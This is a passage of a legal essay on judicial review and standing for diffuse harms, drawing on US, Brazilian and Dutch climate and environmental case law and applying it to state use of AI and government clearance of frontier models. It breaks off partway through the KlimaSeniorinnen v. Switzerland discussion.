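# Judicial review of executive decisions on large-scale AI deployment that affect diffuse populations

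## How judicial review works and why widely spread harm is hard to bring to court

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. The claimant, the person or body that brings the case, challenges an executive decision, meaning an act, a policy or a refusal to act by a president, minister, department or agency. A public body that loses may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully, according to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for the public in England and Wales.

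Most countries still use court procedures designed for disputes between individuals. These procedures work for challenges to a refused visa or a demolished house, but they work less well for a decision that slightly harms millions of people or exposes them to a small added risk. Most of the law on this problem comes from pollution and climate cases. Government decisions on AI raise it again, because an agency can run one algorithm over every benefit recipient in a country, and a minister can approve the release of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most advanced capability of its time) that affects people who will never use it.

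### The stages of a claim

Suppose an agency licenses a waste incinerator on the edge of a town, and a resident believes the licence is unlawful. To challenge it in court, the resident needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring the case. Depending on the country, a claimant may have to prove a legal or factual interest of their own, such as damage already suffered (Iwan-Sojka, 2025, *Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases*). A resident downwind of the chimney can probably do that, but someone 200 kilometres away who dislikes incinerators may not be able to. If they can't, the judge will dismiss the case without deciding whether the agency broke the law. Courts also differ in how they treat associations. In the climate case *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a claim from an association of older Swiss women but not from the individual women who had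 sued with it.

The resident also needs a reviewable act, meaning a government act or omission that the court has power to examine. A signed licence plainly qualifies, but a minister's speech praising incinerators probably does not. The English rule covers a "decision, action or failure to act" in the exercise of a public function, as the Law Society's Gazette notes in *What is judicial review and what is it for?* (2026), so an agency's silence may count. According to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*, claimants can challenge government departments, regulators, local authorities and certain other bodies that perform a public function. Private companies releasing products normally fall outside that list, so a claimant who fears a product has to find a decision that the state made, or should have made, about it.

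The legal ground is the reason the act was unlawful. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, set out the English grounds in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers. The agency may have exceeded its legal powers, for instance by licensing a larger plant than the statute allows. It may have followed an unfair procedure, such as refusing to hear the residents. Or it may have reached a conclusion outside the range of reasonable responses, which is much harder to prove. In some cases the judge also asks whether the measure was proportionate. Other countries have different names for much the same faults.

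How closely a judge examines a decision is a separate question from the ground of review. Judges often show deference, meaning they give weight to the government's own judgment on subjects such as science or national security. One judge may check the agency's emissions estimates line by line while another accepts them because engineers wrote them, and the two may well decide the same case differently. Judges also have limited evidence. Sales explains that English judges in these cases ordinarily hear no witnesses, seldom admit expert evidence and do not routinely order the government to hand over documents. They rely on the duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain all the relevant facts to the court. Sales doubts this will be enough where the public body has used an AI system that even its designers cannot explain, and expects courts to need more expert evidence and perhaps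 cross-examination.

In the last stage, the remedy, a judge may declare the licence unlawful, quash it (cancel its legal effect) or order the agency to do something or stop doing it. Because an incinerator can be running before the judgment arrives, the claimant may also ask for interim relief, a temporary order that a judge makes before deciding the case. A claimant who wins the argument may still get no remedy. The Law Society's Gazette cites the UK Supreme Court's October 2024 ruling on an application by Noeleen McAleenon, which confirmed that remedies in judicial review are discretionary and that judges may refuse one to a claimant who passed over a suitable alternative.

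### What makes an interest diffuse

A diffuse interest is indivisible and shared by an indeterminate group of people. Clean air is the standard example, because no court can award one resident a portion of it and withhold the rest from the neighbours.

The idea owes much to Mauro Cappelletti, an Italian scholar of comparative law. At a 1974 conference in Pavia, he argued that interests in health and the natural environment belong to the collectivity and not to individuals as such, as Calmon (2023) recounts in *Public Civil Action in Brazilian Law*. But most legal systems allow only the holder of a right to sue on it, and a right that everyone holds in common has no obvious claimant. Cappelletti went on to lead the Florence Access-to-Justice Project, a four-year comparative study funded by the Ford Foundation, whose general report Garth and Cappelletti (1978) published as *Access to Justice*.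 The American legal scholar Marc Galanter quotes Cappelletti's later description of the access-to-justice movement as three "waves". Reformers first provided lawyers for the poor, then tried to secure representation for diffuse interests such as those of consumers, and then looked beyond courtroom representation to other approaches, including conciliation.

Brazil's legislators turned the Italian theory into statute with a 1985 law on collective lawsuits, long before Italy had anything comparable. Article 81 of the 1990 Consumer Defence Code then defined three categories of interest that a claimant can defend on behalf of others. The examples below do not come from the Code.

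| Category | Who holds the interest | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | People whom nobody can list and whom only circumstances connect. The interest is indivisible. | The air over a city | A whole electorate's interest in a vote free of AI-driven manipulation |
| Collective | A group, category or class with a legal tie to one another or to the opposing party. The interest is indivisible. | Tenants of one block whose landlord must repair the fire alarm | Recipients of one state benefit, all of whom the agency ranks with the same secret fraud-risk program |
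| Homogeneous individual | Separate people whose separate rights have a common origin. Each share is divisible from the others. | Bank customers who each paid the same unlawful fee | Recipients whose payments one software error reduced |

A practical way to tell diffuse and collective interests from individual ones is to ask whether a court could grant the remedy to one person without granting it to the others. A repaired fire alarm protects every tenant in the block, whereas a bank can refund one customer and not another. In Brazil, court-awarded compensation for damage to a diffuse or collective interest goes to a public fund for projects that benefit those affected, and individuals receive nothing directly, according to Global Legal Post's *Brazil* (2026). Brazil's definitions of these interests apply well beyond consumer law, and claimants filed 105,429 collective actions there in 2025.

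One event can involve all three categories. Calmon's example is the 1967 Boston Marathon, where an official tried to drag Kathrine Switzer off a course closed to women. Society had a diffuse interest in equality between the sexes, women had a collective right in relation to sport, and each woman who wanted to run had an individual claim. A faulty welfare algorithm can be analyzed in the same way, and the type of claim brought affects the outcome. Iwan-Sojka compared Dutch and Australian cases and found that public-interest litigation (a case brought mainly to protect the public, not for personal gain) can get a risk model withdrawn but does nothing for the people the model has already harmed.

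Cappelletti's programme drew objections early. One reviewer, Roman Tomasic, saw little solid evidence that procedural reform made the new rights effective, and another, Austin Sarat, suspected that such reforms could lend the system legitimacy without changing it. In *Access to Justice*, a sequel to the project, Garth, Cappelletti and Trocker (1985) conceded that only empirical research could separate real change from symbolic change. They had a better answer to Tomasic and Philip Lewis's objection that a focus on law and legal institutions neglects how little political power the intended beneficiaries have. The three replied that legislatures had already enacted most of the rights in question, which implied that enough political power stood behind them, and that a legal scholar may fairly assume that enacted rights are supposed to be enforced. That answer is weaker for AI, because where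 no legislature has yet given the public a right to, say, the safety testing of frontier models, a claimant with better access to the courts still has no legal ground for a claim.

### Ten dollars each

Suppose an unlawful decision costs 5 million people 10 dollars each, a total loss of 50 million dollars. A case against the government costs 200,000 dollars and has an even chance of success. The case is then worth 25 million dollars to the whole group, or 125 times its price, but only 5 dollars to any one member.

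More generally, if N people each lose an amount h, a case costs C and the chance of winning is p, the group gains from suing when p × N × h is greater than C. A single person gains only when p × h is greater than C. In this example, any case that costs between 5 dollars and 25 million dollars is worth bringing for the group but not for any one member. Four cents from each person would cover the cost, but nobody has a way to collect it, and each person benefits from a win whether or not they paid.

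People have even less financial reason to seek judicial review, because a successful claimant usually wins an order against the government instead of money, and so does not even recover the 10 dollars. In some countries the loser must also pay the other side's lawyers. Brazil has removed that deterrent for collective actions, where claimants who lose pay no costs unless they sued in bad faith.

Small risks are hard to bring to court for the same reason as small losses. A one-in-a-million chance of death imposed on 5 million people means about five deaths, but no one can know beforehand who will die. Each person's risk is too small to be worth a lawsuit, and some courts will doubt whether it is a harm at all.

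Regulated companies don't face these obstacles. A company that loses $50 million because an agency forbids its product has a strong reason to sue. If the agency allows the product and 5 million people lose $10 each, probably nobody will sue. The total loss is the same, but officials who want to stay out of court will notice that the risk of a lawsuit comes mostly from companies.

One way to bring widely spread harm to court is for one person to sue on everyone's behalf. Roger Diamond tried this in Los Angeles, suing 293 named industries and municipalities over smog on behalf of all 7,119,184 residents of the county. He sought damages and an injunction rather than judicial review, but the obstacle was the same. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Diamond v. General Motors Corp* (1971), a California appeal court upheld the dismissal because the residents' injuries would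 differ so widely that no court could manage a combined trial. Each resident remained free to sue over their own special injury, but hardly anyone will pay to bring such a case.

In the Brazilian terms, the court treated dirty air as seven million separate injuries. If it had treated clean air as one indivisible interest, it would have had no separate injuries to add up. That would have solved only part of the problem, because the court also thought the relief Diamond wanted was beyond its practical power to grant. Collective standing, the entitlement of an association to sue for its members or for a wider public, therefore matters so much in what follows. An association can pool individual stakes as small as four cents, and its members may care about more than money.

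### Harm to society

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) argued in *Beyond the individual* that AI widens this gap. Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour. A person whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm, and the sum of such harms across everyone who passes under the cameras is collective harm. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a society that treats its members equally. These terms can mislead readers who know Brazilian law. Smuha's "collective harm" is a sum of individual harms, so it corresponds most closely to the homogeneous individual category in Article 81, while "societal harm" is nearest to the diffuse one.

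European law mostly relies on individuals to go to court over their own rights. Smuha argues that this fails in three ways. People often do not know that an algorithm has harmed them, or cannot prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). When they do know, the harm may be too small to justify the cost of going to court (the "threshold problem", which is the same as the 10-dollar problem). They may also have clicked "I agree", which weakens their own claim and does not protect other people indirectly affected by the use of their data. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to build up from many uses by many organisations, so no single decision looks like the cause.

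Smuha proposes a remedy borrowed from environmental law, which lets members of the public obtain official information, comment on projects and challenge certain decisions without proving personal injury. Smuha admits that the comparison is imperfect, since an oil spill is far easier to measure than damage to democracy or the rule of law. But a court would not always need to measure the damage. One of the proposed rights would let anyone challenge a public decision on AI that officials took without a proper impact assessment, and a judge can check from the file whether they carried one out. Legislators would first have to make such assessments a legal duty, and Smuha was recommending that the EU's legislators create these rights.

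### Three kinds of executive decision on AI

In one kind of decision, the state itself uses AI on a population. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) cites a count of at least 55 automated systems used by British public bodies, and Sales mentions tools that graded visa applications by risk and picked out welfare claims for investigation. The Dutch government's SyRI system, which a court in The Hague found unlawful in 2020, linked official data to flag possible fraud. Because the state's own act affects identifiable people, standing is less of a worry than secrecy. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards stress that people often learn of such a system only after something has gone wrong.

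In another kind of decision, the state clears or restricts a company's model. For example, it might approve a frontier model for release after safety tests, or forbid its sale. A company whose model is restricted has a clear injury, and the money and lawyers to challenge the decision. Clearing a model affects no one in particular, and any harm comes only after the company releases the model and a user misuses it, so a judge may find the harm too remote from the government's act.

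The government may also fail to act, for example by setting no licensing rule, requiring no test, or not answering a request for either. There is then no decision for a court to quash, so the claimant usually has to show that the law obliged the government to act, or at least to give a lawful reason for refusing, as Massachusetts did over greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

These are not always easy to tell apart. If officials test a model under a voluntary agreement and raise no objection, and the company then releases it, a claimant may argue that the officials cleared it, while the government will answer that it made no decision.

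## Standing in United States federal courts

The Supreme Court treats standing as a constitutional requirement. Article III limits the federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Court has long held that there is no case unless the claimant has a personal stake in it. Congress cannot waive a constitutional limit, so even when a statute authorizes "any person" to sue, most people may lack standing.

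### The *Lujan* test

The modern test for standing comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to consult the Secretary of the Interior or of Commerce to ensure that nothing the agency funds is likely to threaten the survival of an endangered species. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued, arguing that the Act also covered American-funded projects abroad. They won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing.

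Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992) set three requirements for standing, all of which the claimant must prove. The first is an injury in fact, which must be concrete, particular to the claimant, and actual or imminent. The second is causation, meaning that the injury must be fairly traceable to the challenged conduct and not to the independent choice of someone outside the case. The third is redressability, meaning that it must be likely, and not just speculative, that a court order would remedy the injury. General allegations may be enough at the outset, but later the claimant needs sworn statements of specific facts.

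The groups offered sworn statements from two members. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt in 1986, hoped to return and see the Nile crocodile, and objected to American involvement in work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to return to look for elephants and leopards near a development project partly funded by an American agency. When lawyers asked Skilbred for a date, she mentioned the civil war and said she would not go the next year. The Court accepted that the law protects a wish to see an animal, but held that "some day" intentions did not make the harm imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined most of the opinion, conceded that it might seem trivial to require the two women to buy airline tickets.

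For widely spread harm, the more important part of the opinion is its distinction between claimants the government regulates directly and those who complain that it has regulated somebody else too little. Standing is rarely in doubt for the first group. For the second, the harm usually depends on what the other person then does, and standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish. A company whose product an agency forbids can therefore establish standing more easily than the people harmed by a product the agency allows.

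Four justices also thought a court order would not have helped Kelly and Skilbred. The agencies that paid for the projects were not parties to the case, and American money covered less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project, which might well have gone ahead without it.

### Grievances that everyone shares

If a claimant's only complaint is that the government is breaking the law, American courts call the complaint a generalised grievance and dismiss the case. *Lujan* lists examples going back to 1922, when the Supreme Court refused to hear a citizen's challenge to the states' ratification of the Nineteenth Amendment, on women's right to vote. In 1974 the Court turned away a taxpayer who wanted the government to publish the Central Intelligence Agency's spending, and a group that objected to members of Congress holding commissions in the military reserves. The alleged breaches in these cases had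 not affected the claimants differently from anyone else.

Kennedy wrote, however, that it does not matter how many people a decision injures, as long as it injures the claimant in a concrete and personal way. The majority likewise set apart mass frauds and mass accidents, in which each victim has their own injury. An example would be a factory poisoning a reservoir that 2 million people drink from.

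*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) applied this to information. A group of voters wanted the Commission to treat a lobbying organisation, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, as a political committee, which would have required it to publish details of its donors and spending. The Commission refused. The voters said that this denied them information which the law entitled them to and which would help them judge candidates. The Court found an injury in fact because the loss was concrete, even though every voter in the country could have claimed it.

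The result in *Akins* is hard to square with the 1974 ruling on intelligence spending, where the taxpayer also wanted information. The main difference is that the voters in *Akins* relied on a statute, yet the Court had denied in *Lujan* that it matters whether a right comes from Congress or the Constitution. Scalia dissented in *Akins*. The decision is still useful for diffuse interests because a disclosure law can give each member of the public a claim to the same document, and a person who cannot get it has a definite loss.

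### Citizen suits and procedural rights

A citizen-suit law lets members of the public sue a lawbreaker instead of waiting for officials to do so. The citizen-suit provision in the Endangered Species Act covers suits against the United States itself. In *Lujan*, the appeals court had reasoned that Congress required consultation and gave everyone the right to enforce that requirement, so everyone suffered a "procedural injury" when an agency failed to consult.

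In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), six justices held that Congress cannot give everyone standing to sue simply because the government has failed to follow the law. The Constitution gives the President the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Justice Scalia argued that Congress would transfer that duty to the courts if it could turn the public's interest in lawful government into an individual right. People who bring citizen suits must therefore still show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can redress. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who had stopped fishing, swimming and camping at a river because of a company's discharges had standing to sue the company.

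Procedural rights help claimants who already have a concrete interest. In *Lujan*'s example, a person who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can sue if the licensing agency fails to prepare an environmental impact statement, without showing that the statement would have changed the agency's decision, and even if the dam is years from completion. A person at the other end of the country cannot sue, because they have no concrete interest at stake. Smuha proposes letting anyone challenge a public decision on AI that officials took without an impact assessment. In federal court, such a challenge would fail for the same reason, unless the claimant could show that the decision threatened them personally.

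Kennedy's concurring opinion, which Justice David Souter joined, accepted that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that did not previously support standing, provided that the statute identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. The Endangered Species Act did neither, though a better-drafted statute might do both. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court limited this power by holding that a breach of a statutory right is not enough for standing unless the claimant suffered a real harm.

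### Massachusetts and its coastline

In 1999, 19 private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. The EPA collected more than 50,000 public comments and refused in 2003. It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it had that power. Twelve states joined the challenge, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

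Only one claimant in *Massachusetts v. EPA* needed standing, and Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, chose Massachusetts. He relied on a 1907 case in which Georgia sued copper companies in Tennessee over fumes that were killing its forests, and the Court recognised a state's interest in "all the earth and air within its domain". Stevens reasoned that a state gives up powers when it joins the Union, so Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to cut emissions there or negotiate a climate treaty with China. Congress had instead told the EPA to protect Massachusetts, and had created a right to challenge the agency's refusal to regulate in court. The Court concluded that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" in the standing analysis.

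Although climate change harms everyone, the Court found that Massachusetts had suffered an injury of its own because it was losing coastal land that it owned. According to sworn statements that the EPA had not contested, global sea levels rose by 10 to 20 centimetres over the 20th century and the sea had begun to cover land in Massachusetts. The state government owned a good deal of the state's coastal land, including about 53 parks, beaches and reserves, and repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

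The EPA argued that its refusal to regulate made no meaningful difference because new American vehicles contributed so little to global warming, especially as emissions from China and India were growing. The Court answered that regulators usually address large problems in small steps, and that most regulation would be beyond challenge if courts could not review those steps. The emissions were also large. American transport emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total, which would have made it the third-largest emitter if it had been a country. Limits on new vehicles would not stop the sea from rising, but they would slow the growth of emissions whatever other countries did, and reducing the risk "to some extent" was enough for standing. Massachusetts also won on the merits, though the Court required only that the EPA base its reasons on the statute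 and did not order it to regulate.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, wrote that the Clean Air Act gave states no special rights and that the 1907 case concerned remedies, not standing. He also attacked the evidence, because the state's expert predicted a sea-level rise of 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100 but the computer program that mapped the threatened land had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a maximum of 70. He added that since the Act covers only new vehicles, the standards could affect only a fraction of the 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions that came from American vehicles. He thought the majority, by giving Massachusetts "special solicitude", had implicitly admitted that the state failed the normal test.

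The criticism is fair because the Court never said which part of the test was easier for a state, so later claimants could not tell whether a private owner of a flooded beach would have won. Massachusetts's victory also depended on the government not disputing that emissions cause warming. Had the government disputed this, Massachusetts would have had to prove much more.

### Challenges to lax regulation of others

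States' special position has limits. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on whom immigration officers should arrest first, saying the guidelines forced them to spend more on prisons and public services. Eight justices held that the states lacked standing, and five of them reasoned that nobody has a legally protected interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes someone else. The majority distinguished *Massachusetts* as a case about a refusal to make rules. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that lower courts should stop using special solicitude.

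A year later, the Supreme Court decided *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone in 2016 and 2021, for instance by reducing the number of required doctor visits. Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion sued. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court unanimously held that they lacked standing.

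The doctors said that they would have to treat more patients with complications, against their consciences and at the expense of other patients. The Court replied that federal law already protected doctors who refuse to take part in an abortion, and that the claim about lost time lacked evidence. It also objected that if extra patients were enough for standing, a doctor could sue when the EPA relaxed emission standards, when a school started a football league, or when an agency raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour. Claimants who challenge the regulation of others must show a predictable chain of events leading to their own injury. The Court has accepted such chains for a regulated firm's competitors and customers, for people who use a public forest, and for owners of neighbouring land.

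The associations argued that they had been forced to pay for their own studies of the drug and for petitions to the FDA. The Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose a policy. Otherwise any group in America could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar to oppose it. The Court had found standing in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) because the claimant ran a housing advice service, which the defendant's false information about vacant flats had disrupted. The Court also rejected the argument that if these claimants could not sue, nobody could. It has long rejected that argument and leaves such questions to politics.

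Drug approval is probably the closest parallel in these cases to clearing an AI model, so *Alliance* hurts a safety group that plans to base standing on its own research and campaigning costs. The group could still sue on behalf of a member who has an injury of their own. Under a 1977 precedent, it must also show that the case fits its purpose and does not need the member's participation. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Alliance* but doubted that the Constitution allows associations to sue for their members. If a majority came to share this view, associations would lose their main way of pooling small individual stakes.

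Lower courts have applied *Alliance* to very different groups. In April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit relied heavily on it in rejecting a challenge to a Texas immigration law by two legal-services organisations and a county, according to 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* (2026).

### The Supreme Court in 2026

Claimants with a distinct stake can still establish standing. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (January 2026), the Supreme Court allowed candidates to challenge a state rule on counting postal ballots. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that candidates have a personal stake in the counting of votes, distinct from the public's, whether they win or lose. Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Elena Kagan relied only on the money at stake, as the legal scholar Steve Vladeck reports, and two other justices dissented. In April the Court also found standing for a religious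 nonprofit that was itself the target of government action, a state's demand for its donors' details, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026).

In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*, decided on August 31, 2026, a preservation group challenged the new ballroom at the White House. To establish standing, it relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who lives in Washington and regularly visits the area. She said the building's size would spoil the view. Five Supreme Court justices held that the group probably lacked standing because offence or distaste is not a concrete injury, even when the person who feels it is an expert. They suspended a lower court's order that would have halted most of the above-ground work.

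Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with three colleagues, pointed out that wanting to look at a crocodile could satisfy the test under *Lujan*, but wanting to look at the White House now could not. The majority answered that successful environmental claimants had lost more than a view, such as the use of a river for swimming. Roberts replied that people enjoy a historic building mainly by looking at it. The order was interim, and the majority found only that the government was likely to win, so the Court may still rule more narrowly. For now, a claimant who cares about a shared place would be wise to show that they use it for something besides looking.

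### The young climate claimants

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued in 2015 that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, dismissed the case in 2020 by two votes to one. It accepted that the claimants had been injured, but held that no court could order and supervise a national plan to cut emissions. The claimants then asked only for a declaration that the government's conduct was unlawful. The Ninth Circuit ordered that version dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

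Another 22 young people brought *Lighthiser v. Trump* in 2025, a narrower challenge to three executive orders in which President Trump told agencies to expand energy production, including coal. They said the orders violated their rights to life and liberty, according to ELR's case summary, *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). A federal judge in Montana dismissed the claim. In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), an unpublished ruling of June 2 that sets no precedent, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the claimants had suffered an injury.

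The judges found the causal link too speculative because agencies weigh many factors and might have taken the same steps under other powers without the orders. They also thought the remedy would be unworkable. The claimants wanted to undo staff cuts, research grant cancellations and changes to the wording of government websites, and to block expected rule changes, so a court would have had to decide whether each of hundreds of actions carried out one of the orders. The judges thought Congress expects claimants to challenge agency actions case by case.

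In Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026), the claimants' lawyers object to having to fight one agency action at a time while the harm grows. Challenging single actions is also difficult because one drilling lease adds far less to world emissions than all the vehicles in *Massachusetts* did, and these claimants are not a state. The government will say that a single lease makes no difference to them, but if they challenge the whole policy, the court will say that it cannot manage the case.

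Article III's standing requirements do not bind state courts. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews of projects. They relied on the Montana constitution's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment. They won at trial in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court upheld the judgment six to one in December 2024. It held that they had standing even though climate change affects everyone in the state. Rikki Held, the lead claimant, was also a claimant in *Lighthiser*.

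The different standing rules explain only part of the contrast. The Montana claimants also had an express environmental right, which the federal Constitution lacks, and they asked the court to strike down one provision. A court can make and enforce that order much more easily than one covering the energy policy of the whole federal government.

### The dispute over the doctrine

Scalia defended strict standing rules in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers* (1983), an article he wrote as an appeals court judge nine years before *Lujan*. He wrote that a claimant must first answer the question "What's it to you?", a line the Court repeated in *Alliance*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities against the majority. In his view, when an unlawful decision harms everyone alike, the majority can defend itself at elections, and a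 judge who steps in on its behalf is doing the work of elected officials. Scalia accepted that some laws would therefore go unenforced and thought this healthy, since the public may no longer want an old law enforced.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized *Lujan* in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). Article III does not mention injury. English courts had sometimes heard cases against officials from people with no personal stake, and early Congresses passed laws that rewarded informers for suing. The Supreme Court adopted "injury in fact" as a test only in 1970. Sunstein argued that courts should ask whether the law gives the claimant a right to sue, and should respect that right even if Congress has given it to everybody. He added that judges have to decide which losses deserve to count as an "injury" and cannot simply observe one as a plain fact.

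Scalia's claim that the majority can look after itself is weakest for diffuse harms. A person who won't pay for a lawsuit over 10 dollars is unlikely to change their vote over it either, while the company on the other side has a strong reason to lobby. In *Lujan*, elected politicians had also already acted by writing the citizen-suit provision into the Act. Scalia's argument about the President's duties is stronger, but it would also apply to suits by regulated companies. In those suits too, a judge checks whether the executive has obeyed the law, and few people think the judge has taken over the President's job.

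Kennedy gave a more practical reason for requiring a concrete injury, which is that parties with a real stake argue their cases better. But buying a plane ticket, which might have given Skilbred standing, would not have changed how well the lawyers for Defenders of Wildlife argued the case.

Sunstein's history is good but not conclusive. Rewards for informers mostly concerned suits against private wrongdoers, and *Lujan* expressly sets aside cases in which Congress pays a bounty to someone who sues a private party for the government's benefit. The old English cases against officials are closer precedents, though scholars disagree about how freely strangers could bring them. Sunstein's approach also depends on a statute, so it would have allowed Defenders of Wildlife to sue but offers little to the claimants in *Juliana*, who had only the Constitution to rely on and wanted a judge to oversee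 national policy. Scalia's concern about the role of judges is most persuasive in a case like that.

After the ballroom ruling, the constitutional lawyer Michael Dorf renewed the criticism in *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026), published on Dorf on Law. He would let Congress override standing limits, which he thinks have a perverse effect on conservation law. If the government illegally harms polar bears in Alaska, a tourist with firm plans to see them can sue, even though the visit may itself disturb the bears. Someone who cares deeply about polar bears but stays at home cannot, although the statute allows "any person" to sue.

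The Court worries mainly about the number of lawsuits, and in *Alliance* it warned of 330 million citizens coming to federal court whenever they think the government has broken the law. Dorf replies that Congress has a record of adjusting the courts' jurisdiction to prevent floods of cases. Brazil's many collective actions suggest that generous standing rules can produce a great deal of litigation, but they include claims against private companies, and losing claimants there rarely pay costs. Congress could run a small test by letting anyone sue under one statute and counting the cases, but under *Lujan* the courts would dismiss most of them.

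## Standing for associations in European courts

An American association can sue over a widely shared harm only if at least one of its members could have sued alone. Several European courts have dropped that condition in climate cases. The Dutch courts did so first, relying on a general rule about group actions that is not specific to climate.

### *Urgenda* and the Dutch rule

Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code, in force since 1994, lets a foundation or association go to court to protect the "similar interests" of other people, who need not be members or give it a mandate. The organisation's statutes must cover the interest, and it must first try to reach an agreement with the defendant. Under the version that applied until 2020, a person could avoid the effect of the judgment by objecting, unless the ruling could not exclude individuals. A ruling on national emissions cannot exclude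 individuals because the interest at stake is diffuse.

Parliament tightened the article in 2020. An organisation must now show that it is representative and well governed, though a court may waive most of the new conditions if the organisation sues for an idealistic purpose and does not ask for damages.

Urgenda, a foundation that campaigns for a faster switch to sustainable energy, sued the Dutch state in 2013 together with 886 citizens. Until 2011 the government had aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30% between 1990 and 2020, but it then lowered its target to 20%, the EU's overall figure. On the evidence before the court, its policies would achieve 17% at most. In June 2015 the District Court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25% by the end of 2020. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court did so on 20 December 2019.

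Urgenda had little trouble establishing standing. The Dutch Supreme Court found that residents' interests in avoiding dangerous climate change were similar enough for Urgenda to "bundle" them in one claim, according to *Standing* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on climate litigation. The state objected only to Urgenda's claim to act for people abroad and for future generations, an objection the higher courts did not have to settle because the interests of present residents were enough. The District Court had dismissed the separate claims of 886 citizens because they would gain nothing beyond what Urgenda's claim could win for everyone.

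The Dutch state had a better argument about the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty on which the higher courts based their rulings. Article 34 allows only a "victim" of a violation to complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and Urgenda, as a foundation, could not itself suffer harms such as death in a heatwave. The Supreme Court replied that Article 34 governs access to the Strasbourg court and does not determine who may sue in a Dutch court, where Urgenda was acting for residents who were themselves victims.

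The courts disagreed about the source of the state's duty. The District Court relied on Dutch tort law, which requires everyone, including the state, to take reasonable care not to expose others to danger. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court relied on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention, which protect life and private and family life. They held that these articles oblige a state to act against a real and immediate risk even if the harm is decades away and threatens the population at large rather than identifiable people.

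The 25% figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC found that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees. The Supreme Court noted that governments had repeatedly endorsed this range, that the Dutch government had once aimed for 30%, and that it had never explained why a smaller cut would be responsible. The court therefore ordered a cut of at least 25%, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the government. The state objected that the range applied to a group of countries and did not set a target for any one of them. That is true, and the step from a group's target to a single country's legal minimum is the weakest part of the judgment. But the state offered no alternative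 figure, and it is hard to see why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group's minimum.

The state also argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The Supreme Court answered, much as the US Supreme Court had in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that each country must do its part and that every reduction leaves more room in the world's remaining carbon budget.

### *KlimaSeniorinnen* v. Switzerland

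Unlike the Dutch judges, the European Court of Human Rights could not avoid Article 34. It has always refused to hear an *actio popularis*, a claim that any member of the public may bring in the general interest. *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) is its leading ruling on how associations can still bring climate claims.

The applicants were four older women and an association of more than 2,000 women whose average age was 73. They complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions as heatwaves became more frequent and more dangerous for women their age. The Swiss courts had rejected the four women's case for lack of standing and thought it unnecessary to decide whether the association could sue.

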